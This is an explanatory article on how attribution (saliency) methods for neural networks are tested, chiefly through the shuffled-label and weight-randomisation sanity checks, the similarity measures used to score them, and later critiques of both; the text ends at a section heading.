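# Testing attribution methods by changing labels or models, and how such tests differ from localisation tests

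## Attribution methods and the missing answer key

An attribution method scores each feature of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a neural network to its diagnosis, and an engineer might use one to find out why a network keeps making the same mistake. Both need the scores to reflect what the network actually used, and researchers check this in two broad ways. One is to change the labels a model learned from, or the model itself, and see whether the scores respond as they should. The other is a localisation test, in which researchers mark the right part of the input beforehand and measure how much of the score lands there.

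### What goes in and what comes out

An attribution method takes a trained model, one input, and the output class to explain. For example, the model might be a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes by computing a class score for each and choosing the class with the highest score. If a user picks a photograph and the class "tiger cat", the method returns one number per pixel. These numbers form a saliency map, which software often draws as a heatmap over the photograph. If the photograph also shows a dog, the class "boxer" should give a different map.

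Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution method's result as a vector that distributes credit or blame for the prediction among the input features. The prediction is usually the raw class score, before the network's last step (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so the common methods produce a score for every number in the list. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, get one score per word by multiplying each number by its score and adding up the products.

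### Seven ways to compute a map

A network gives an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$ a class score $S(x)$. The simplest attribution method is the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the score changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) reasoned that the score is a complicated function of the whole image, but that close to any one image it is approximated by a linear formula whose weights are the gradient. They took the absolute values of these weights and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

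Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the input went to zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that if the software encodes black as zero, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

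Both methods depend on the slope at a single point, and that can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the very common network unit that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the only feature there is gets no credit for the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of the features (for photographs, typically a black image), and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from there to $x$:

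$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore one half, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. The two match because Integrated Gradients scores always add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness.

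SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, makes $n$ copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise $g_k$ to each, and averages the resulting maps $M$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + g_k)$$

The reason is that gradients can change sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart. Using more than 50 copies made little further difference to the maps.

Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient is computed. Normally, a backward pass carries a signal from the class score back through the layers to the pixels, and each ReLU unit blocks the signal if the unit's input was negative. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) also block the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. They acknowledge that the result is no longer a true gradient.

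Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the picture some pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and then compute the map $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they mention, so they stretch it to the size of the picture. Multiplying it by a Guided Backpropagation map gives a sharper map, Guided Grad-CAM.

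Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the class score itself and hands it down layer by layer. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each neuron $i$ below it a share in proportion to what $i$ had contributed:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

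Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Implementations usually add a small constant ε to keep the denominator away from zero. Bach and colleagues stress that many rules would conserve the total, so LRP is a family of methods. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the rule above reduces to gradient times input in networks built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, provided ε shrinks to zero and the denominator includes the bias terms. Agreement between the two methods in such a network therefore does not independently confirm either one.

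### The same methods on a linear model

A linear model makes the differences easy to see. Let $S(x) = w \cdot x$, and let the baseline be zero. The gradient is $w$ for every input, so SmoothGrad, which averages many gradients, also gives $w$. Gradient times input gives $w_i x_i for each feature. Integrated Gradients gives the same result, because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input, so the integral is $w_i$, which is then multiplied by $x_i - 0$. The LRP rule also gives $w_i x_i$. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM do not apply, because a linear model has neither ReLU units nor convolutional layers.

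*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mistakenly gives $w/2$ instead of $w$ in this derivation of Integrated Gradients, because of an extra α in the integral. Completeness requires the scores to add up to $w \cdot x$, but the printed version adds up to half of that. The error doesn't affect comparisons between maps, because halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged.

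Some invented numbers show what is at stake in the choice of method.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Input $x$ | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP | 2 | −4 | 0 |

The gradient assigns the most importance to feature 3, and the other three methods assign it none. Neither map is wrong, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, while the product measures how much the feature contributes to the output of −2.

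### Why nobody has the answer key

Anyone can check an attribution for a linear model by reading off the weights. A deep network allows no such check, and nobody knows in advance which features it uses. Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues concede that the speckle might be an artefact or might accurately show how the network classifies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that every feature has an unknown score but there is only one prediction to fit the scores to, so infinitely many maps would fit. In practice, the methods disagree considerably. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues on six methods and four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

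One way to test an attribution method is to scramble the pixels it scores highest and see whether the class score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may fall only because the scrambled image is unlike anything in the network's training data. They report that they could think of no empirical test that distinguishes between artefacts of the altered data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

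Selvaraju and colleagues built a reference map by covering patches of an image and recording how much the class score changed. They then compared each method's map with this reference over 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Both figures are low, but they are hard to interpret because covering patches is itself an attribution method and also produces unnatural images.

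### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They argue that trusting a map because it looks right, which is tempting without an answer key, confuses the two. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they think plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the most dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached it.

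Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of explanations should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human-supplied labels have the same problem, because they record people's views of what the model ought to use. Evidence that explanations help users do better at a task does not show that they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though every explanation would be false.

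Selvaraju and colleagues report the opposite case, in which maps were informative because they looked wrong. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs from an image search. Grad-CAM maps highlighted the face and hairstyle, which the network should not have been relying on. But 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men, and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82% to 90%. That improvement is decent evidence that the maps had been faithful, though they would have scored poorly on a test of whether maps match expectations.

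### Three expectations in place of a key

Researchers can state how a faithful map should behave and check whether it does. The tests rest on three expectations: the map should change when the reasons for the model's output change, stay the same when those reasons stay the same, and fall on a region that someone has marked as correct. Each expectation needs a premise about the model that comes from a source other than the map.

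The attributions should be expected to change only if the model's reasons changed. An experimenter can make that very likely with a drastic intervention, such as replacing all of the model's learned parameters with random numbers.

It is harder to justify expecting two maps to be the same. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this expectation to an assumption they find throughout the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is doubtful as a general claim. Suppose that cows and grass always appear together in a set of photographs. A network that detects cows and a network that detects grass will then give identical answers on all of them, but faithful maps for the two should differ. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical maps only when two networks' outputs agree on every possible input. The cow and grass networks don't meet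 that condition, because they would disagree on a picture of an empty meadow. LRP does not always satisfy even this narrower requirement, since its scores can depend on a network's internal structure.

Scoring an attribution method against a marked region assumes that the model uses what is in the region. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also highlighted the leaf, and the leaf may well have helped the network. Unless the experimenter has separate reasons to believe that the model needs the region, a score for hitting it measures how plausible the attribution looks.

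Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find some input on which it is wrong. They ask for degrees of faithfulness instead, which requires a measure of how similar two maps are.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

Spearman's rank correlation is the measure that recurs most. It ranks the features of each map from lowest to highest score and compares the ranks. With $n$ features, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, it is

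$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 when two maps put the scores in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed and around 0 when the maps are unrelated. Pearson correlation has the same range but is calculated from the scores themselves, by dividing their covariance by the product of their standard deviations, so a few very large scores can dominate it.

Adebayo and colleagues compute Spearman's rank correlation in two versions, one on the signed scores and one on their absolute values. The two versions can give very different results. For the two maps in the table above, (2, −1, 3) and (2, −4, 0), the signed version gives 0.5, so the maps count as fairly similar, but the absolute version gives −1, so they count as exactly opposed. Pearson correlation on the signed scores gives 0.84, which counts them as similar.

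Whether to use signed or absolute gradients depends on the data. Smilkov and colleagues point out that handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection are always white on black, so a positive gradient there has a consistent meaning. A ball in a photograph may be darker or lighter than its background, and the sign of the gradient flips with it, which is a reason to ignore the sign. However, if a change to the model scrambles the signs but leaves the magnitudes alone, the absolute gradients stay the same and the test misses the change.

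These correlations take no account of where the pixels lie. The structural similarity index (SSIM) does, by sliding a small window over both maps and comparing what is inside. For windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps. Adebayo and colleagues used windows 5 pixels wide, and added a related measure that correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

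To find out how unrelated maps score, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four similarity measures came out within 0.002 of zero, which sets the bottom of the scale. How far similarity has to fall before a map counts as changed is still a matter of judgement.

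## Training a second model on shuffled labels: Adebayo and colleagues, 2018

Training a model on meaningless labels drastically changes what its predictions are based on. Adebayo and colleagues motivate their shuffled-label test, which they call the data randomization test, with an example in which a researcher assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random and trains a network on them. If an attribution method gives the same maps for this network as for one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps cannot be explaining how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

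### The procedure

The experimenter first shuffles the labels of the training set, so that each image gets the label of another image picked at random. Each label is as common as before but carries no information about the image.

The experimenter then trains a second network with the same architecture on the shuffled set until it gets more than 95% of the training labels right. The shuffled labels follow no rule, so the network has to memorise the label for each image. The idea came from work by Zhang and colleagues, who had shown that modern networks can do this easily. On new images the second network does no better than guessing, or about 10% accuracy with ten classes. The experimenter computes maps for both networks on the same test images and measures how similar the maps are.

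The 95% threshold ensures that the second network has learned something, so the test compares two trained networks, only one of which was trained on correct labels. An untrained network would also guess at random on new images, but comparing maps with one is a different experiment, the weight-randomisation test.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, which shows handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which shows items of clothing. Both are collections of small greyscale pictures with ten classes. They used a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions. The convolutional network had layers of 32 and 64 filters followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, and the perceptron had hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units. When trained on the true MNIST labels, the convolutional network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly and the perceptron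 98.7%.

### Results by method

The paper shows the rank correlations as bar charts and doesn't give the numbers in the text, so its results are mostly descriptive. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps also changed, becoming more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps looked different, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and someone glancing at one could mistake it for a sensible explanation.

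Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave the most problematic results. Their maps changed, mainly in the signs of the scores, but still clearly showed the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one, even though the network had learned nothing general. They saw similar effects on Fashion MNIST.

From this test and weight randomisation together, Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. For the other methods, they report that visual inspection and the rankings give conflicting results. Later authors have resolved this conflict in opposite ways. Sarpong and Commey, relying on the 2018 paper, record gradient times input and Integrated Gradients as passing the shuffled-label test. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That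 Passes the Sanity Checks*, treat gradient times input as failing. They repeated the test on MNIST with AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, which they trained to more than 98% accuracy on shuffled labels, and found that a handwritten 3 was still visible in the map.

### Why the digit stays visible

The digit remains visible in the attribution maps because the background of an MNIST image is black. Gradient times input always gives black pixels a score of zero, as does Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, so any nonzero scores lie on the digit, whatever the network has learned.

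An invented example with eight pixels shows the effect. Five pixels are black and three belong to the digit. The gradients $u$ and $v$ come from two unrelated networks.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient $u$ | 0.9 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gradient $v$ | 0.3 | −1.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
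| Product $x \cdot u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Product $x \cdot v$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The rank correlation between the two gradients is −0.02 with signs and 0.07 with absolute values, so both versions correctly indicate that the gradients are unrelated. For the two products, the correlation with absolute values is 0.91 (tied pixels share their average rank). With signs, it is −0.53, because pixels 6 and 7 have opposite signs in the two maps. Taking absolute values removes those sign differences and leaves only the outline that both maps get from the input.

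The effect is stronger in a larger image. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that belong to the digit, and suppose the gradients of the two networks have nothing in common. With absolute values, the expected rank correlation between the products is approximately

$$\rho = \frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p)+p^2}$$

In both maps, all the black pixels rank below all the digit's pixels, and this shared split affects the correlation more than the disorder within the digit does. If the digit covers a fifth of the image, the formula gives 0.98. The signed correlation would be around zero, provided that positive and negative scores are equally common. An experimenter could therefore report near-perfect similarity or none for the same pair of maps, depending on whether they keep the signs of the scores.

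Adebayo and colleagues ran a related experiment on ImageNet photographs, where few pixels are exactly zero. They multiplied each photograph by two random vectors and compared the products. The input still dominated the products, even when the random vectors differed drastically. One of the paper's reviewers thought the deeper problem was that these methods give zero a special role. This makes some sense for digits, where zero means no ink, but in a photograph zero means black, which is a colour like any other.

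Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the explanation directly by computing Integrated Gradients on MNIST with and without multiplying by $x_i - x'_i$, for a network trained on shuffled labels. The maps kept the structure of the input with this factor and looked random without it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users compare both versions before interpreting a map. Guided Backpropagation has no such factor, so the digits that persist in its maps must come from its altered backward pass.

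### What a failure or a pass shows

Adebayo and colleagues describe the test as a search for invariances, meaning changes to the data or the model that do not change the map. A method is unsuitable for any task that conflicts with one of its invariances. If its maps stay the same when the model is trained on shuffled labels, the method can't explain the relationship between inputs and outputs that a network learned, or help find out why the network makes mistakes. It could still be useful for other tasks, such as outlining the objects in a picture.

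A pass supports a much weaker conclusion, because it shows only that the map changed. A method that returned new random numbers every time would pass with a correlation near zero. Another reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues said that such checks can identify bad explanations but not good ones, and predicted that optimising for them would not advance the field much.

Gupta and Arora show how a method can be built to pass the shuffled-label test. Their variant computes gradient times input for every class. It keeps a pixel's score for the chosen class only if that score is the highest positive or lowest negative score for that pixel across all classes, and otherwise sets it to zero. On an AlexNet trained with shuffled labels, the 3 disappeared from the map. Gupta and Arora explain that this should happen if the gradients are effectively random, because every class is then equally likely to have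 the highest or lowest score at a pixel. With ten classes, the chosen class would keep its score at only about one in five of the digit's pixels.

Gupta and Arora also argue, using a simplified mathematical model, that a properly trained network's map keeps much of its content because the gradient for the predicted class is correlated with the input. This is a reason to expect a usable map, but neither the argument nor the shuffled-label test can provide evidence that the surviving pixels are the ones the network relied on. Gupta and Arora call for subtler checks that disrupt the network less. Fel and colleagues took a step in that direction in 2022 by shuffling only some of the labels.

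### The correct map for a network that memorised

The conclusion drawn when a method fails the test also has a gap, because it assumes that faithful maps of the two networks would differ, and nobody knows what a faithful map of the second network looks like. Adebayo and colleagues do not describe one and require only that it should not resemble the first network's map. Gupta and Arora are more specific and say they would expect the structure of the digit to vanish from the map of a network fitted to random labels.

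That expectation is doubtful. A network has to tell tens of thousands of images apart to give them their arbitrary labels, and pictures of digits differ only in where the ink is. The corners are black in almost every picture, so they are useless for memorising. A faithful map should therefore concentrate on the strokes and the places where strokes might have been, whether the network has memorised the labels or learned to recognise digits properly. The reviewer who objected to the special role of zero also told Adebayo and colleagues that the features that help a network classify an image may be the same ones that help it memorise the image, but still hoped to see a difference between the maps. After the authors revised the paper, the reviewer raised the score but still found no thorough discussion of the test.

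The signs, however, may differ between the two networks. In the first network, the score for class "0" rises when a picture looks like a zero. In the second, it rises when a picture resembles the tenth of the training images that were randomly given the label 0, most of which show other digits. A stroke that counts towards the class in one network could easily count against it in the other. Faithful maps of the two networks might therefore cover the same pixels with unrelated signs, as the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did in 2018.

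This does not vindicate those two methods, because the random numbers in the table produce the same pattern. But it makes a visible digit weak evidence against a method unless there is independent reason to think the second network ignores the digit. The signed comparison is better justified, since the two networks certainly compute different class scores.

Using test images adds a further difficulty, because the second network memorised its training images and its output on a new image is a side effect of that memorising. Maps of training images would at least explain answers the network had learned to give.

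### Text, time series and brain scans

The black background matters much less outside pictures of digits. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and then repeated the training with shuffled labels. The word scores from Integrated Gradients looked quite different for the two models. The evidence is a display of highlighted sentences, which doesn't measure how different the scores were.

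Kokhlikyan and colleagues, who randomised model weights, give two reasons why the input influences attributions less for text than for images. A word's embedding lacks the strong spatial pattern of an image, and summing the scores for each word lets positive and negative values cancel. Both reasons should apply equally when the labels are shuffled.

They also came closer than the other reruns to testing whether the second model's map was correct. They computed infidelity, the average squared error when the attribution scores are used to predict how perturbing the input will change the output. Infidelity hardly differed between the two models, so by this measure the changed maps described the second model about as well as the original maps described the first.

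Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, applied the test to time series, using a one-dimensional version of AlexNet and twelve attribution methods. They report detailed results for a collection of recordings with 20 classes and say that their other datasets gave similar results. The rank correlations between maps from the true-label and shuffled-label networks were between 0.05 and 0.2. Correlations for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and the related method GradientShap were about three times as high as those for the plain gradient. Mercier and colleagues judged even these low enough to show that the maps depended on the labels.

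An example from Mercier and colleagues shows how easy it is to overlook the question of which map is correct. They computed maps for a network trained on shuffled labels, using a series whose true label depends on a single abnormal peak. Integrated Gradients still marked the peak, and the other methods did much worse. Mercier and colleagues present this as Integrated Gradients keeping up its performance, but by the logic of the shuffled-label test, an unchanged map is a bad sign. The result may also come from the method's arithmetic, because their baseline is zero, the average of the data, and a large peak therefore gets a large multiplier in any network. The network may also have really used the peak, which would be a convenient feature for memorising that kind of series.

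In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) trained three-dimensional convolutional networks on three datasets of brain scans to identify what people were doing or feeling. With shuffled labels, the networks reached training accuracies of 85.1%, 98.7% and 98.4%. The first was below the 95% that Adebayo and colleagues had required. Accuracy on held-out scans was close to chance for all three.

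Thomas and colleagues compared maps by mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence between two maps. Unlike a signed correlation, it counts two maps as similar even if one is the other with every sign reversed. The maps that changed most came from the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLift SHAP. DeepLift SHAP scores features by comparing the network's response to an input with its responses to a sample of other inputs. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which Adebayo and colleagues had rejected, were thus among the best performers.

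In the same study, Thomas and colleagues measured faithfulness a second way, by setting the highest-scoring points in each scan to zero and recording how many they had to remove before accuracy fell to chance. Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient times input and DeepLift SHAP needed fewer removals than the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Apart from DeepLift SHAP, the methods that responded most to shuffled labels did worse at finding the points that the network needed. The removal test is also biased, because it replaces values with zero and several of the methods that did best on it measure importance relative to zero. Still, the disagreement between the two tests is a good reason not to treat a larger change under shuffling as a sign of a more faithful method.

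These reruns also suggest that whether a method passes depends on more than the method itself. Guided Backpropagation failed on digits but did well on brain scans, where the network and similarity measure were also different. Sarpong and Commey caution that results depend on the implementation, architecture and dataset, although their own entries for this test are based only on the 2018 paper.

### Later use of the test

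Papers that propose new attribution methods sometimes cite passing the test as evidence for their method. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) follows the original procedure, including the 95% threshold, with VGG-19, a large image network, and concludes that the proposed method passes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of the original tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them.

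More recent papers often use weight randomisation, which replaces a network's weights with random numbers, as a sanity check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) and *Playing the network backward* (2026) all apply it to their own methods, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) combines it with a check that scrambles the input's pixels. A likely reason for the preference is that weight randomisation requires no training, whereas Thomas and colleagues trained their ordinary networks for 40 passes through the data and needed 2,000 to make networks memorise shuffled labels.

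## Replacing trained weights with random ones, and two objections

A trained network's weights hold everything it has learned from its data. The weight-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced alongside the shuffled-label test, replaces the weights with random numbers and compares the attribution maps from before and after. If a map hardly changes, it can't help anyone find faults in the trained network, because a network that has learned nothing gives nearly the same map. Later researchers' two main objections are that the scoring favours noisy methods over faithful ones and that the result depends on which images and task the experimenter picks.

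### Two ways to randomise a network

In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so new weights always give a new map. For a deep network, we have to run the test to find out whether the map changes.

In the cascading version of the test, the experimenter randomises the top layer, which produces the class scores, and computes a new map, then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. In the independent version, the experimenter randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

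The main experiment used Inception v3, a large convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The correct class is among its five best guesses for 93.9% of the test photographs. Adebayo and colleagues replaced its weights in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time, with values drawn from a truncated normal distribution. A uniform distribution gave the same results. They also ran the test on their small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

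### Which maps changed

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps showed no change in any network or dataset, however many layers the cascade had randomised. They also stayed almost the same when any single layer was randomised on its own. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised all the weights of a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The Guided Backpropagation maps from before and after were virtually indistinguishable.

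Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients again gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had become random, and SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. As with shuffled labels, the results were mixed because both methods multiply by the input.

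The treatment of signs had already caused a dispute. Adebayo and colleagues had reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that random and learned weights give similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test if the scores keep their signs. They also printed the sum of the scores under each map, which is related to the class score by completeness. Adebayo and colleagues rescale every map to the same range before comparing, which discards this sum. They acknowledge that this hides a property of Integrated Gradients, but argue that it doesn't affect how people perceive the maps.

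The result for Grad-CAM is also less clear than the summary suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation, and these two methods had the highest scores in the chart. SSIM alone therefore gives no basis for passing one and failing the other. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may partly explain their high score.

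### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, so it cannot explain a prediction. But Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, and most similar to those of Guided Backpropagation and its variants. An object's outline often coincides with the part of the image a person expects the network to use, so a viewer can easily mistake the edges for an explanation.

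They work out why edges appear for a very small network, which applies one 3-by-3 filter $w$ across a greyscale image, passes the results through ReLU units and adds everything up:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is on and 0 if it is off. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

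The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are on. In an area of uniform brightness, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so either all nine units are on and the gradient is the sum of the nine weights, or all nine are off and the gradient is zero. Near an edge, some units are on and others off, so the map varies there and is flat elsewhere. This holds for any filter, including a random one.

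The derivation is limited to the plain gradient, which did change in Inception v3, so it doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation failed there. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle may apply to stacked layers.

### Why some maps ignore the upper layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf offer a more specific explanation in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). They tested several methods that alter the backward pass and found that many fail, including LRP and Deconvolution, a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation. The only one that passed was DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

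A backward pass multiplies a list of scores by one matrix per layer. Many of the altered rules make these matrices non-negative, and the product of many non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix produces the same map from any starting scores, apart from a scale factor.

Two-number lists are enough to show the effect. Suppose that each layer multiplies the scores by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

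and that the starting lists $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ stand for two different classes. After three layers they have become $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, has risen from 0 to 0.997. Negative entries can prevent this convergence, which is why Sixt and colleagues consider negative scores crucial.

This is important evidence for the test because it links failure to a defect that matters to users. A method with this problem would give nearly the same map for "boxer" as for "tiger cat", even on a fully trained network. Sixt and colleagues found that LRP maps on VGG-16, a widely used image network, were insensitive to the class, at least with one common rule.

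### A conflict with occlusion tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that a map should change when the weights change, but they reject ranking methods by how much it changes. They began with a conflict between the weight-randomisation test and an occlusion test.

They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. For each map, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches, one after another, with the same patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. Replacing the patches chosen by Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the prediction much more than replacing those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. In the weight-randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did worse than these three methods.

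The occlusion result also has a weakness, because blurring mainly removes edges and texture. A map that simply marks edges will therefore pick patches where blurring changes the image a lot, whatever the network relies on. The comparison does not include an edge detector, which would have been a useful control. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect criterion, since it produces implausible images and its results depend on how the image is altered. They point out that it at least measures something about the trained network, whereas no one deploys a network with random weights.

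### Why noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues prove that uninformative maps can do extremely well in the weight-randomisation test. SSIM is a product of two fractions, and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ between the two maps appears only in the second. Suppose that the average score in each window is fixed and that the covariance is not negative. The absolute value of SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum satisfies

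$$|\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)| \le \frac{c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

To prove the bound, note that the first fraction never exceeds 1, because $2\mu_a\mu_b$ is never larger than $\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2$. Setting the covariance to zero leaves only the small constant $c_2$ in the second fraction's numerator. For example, if both variances are 0.05 and $c_2$ is 0.0009, the bound is about 0.009.

Two independent arrays of random noise have an expected covariance of zero, so a method that returned only random numbers would get close to the best possible score. Even if negative covariances are allowed, noise scores very near zero.

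Changing the measure doesn't help, because Binder and colleagues prove the same result for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps scaled to the same average square. The expected squared difference is largest at zero covariance, where it equals 2 if the average score in either map is zero. In their experiments, this difference was close to 2 for the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

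This mathematics shows only that unrelated maps have low similarity. It matters because Balduzzi and colleagues had already shown that gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. These gradients are not literally random, since computing the gradient twice on the same network gives the same map. But if a map already looks like noise, a low similarity after randomisation may be weak evidence about whether the map had captured what the network learned. The score reflects both the new weights and the noisiness of the method, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

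### Parts of a faithful map should stay the same

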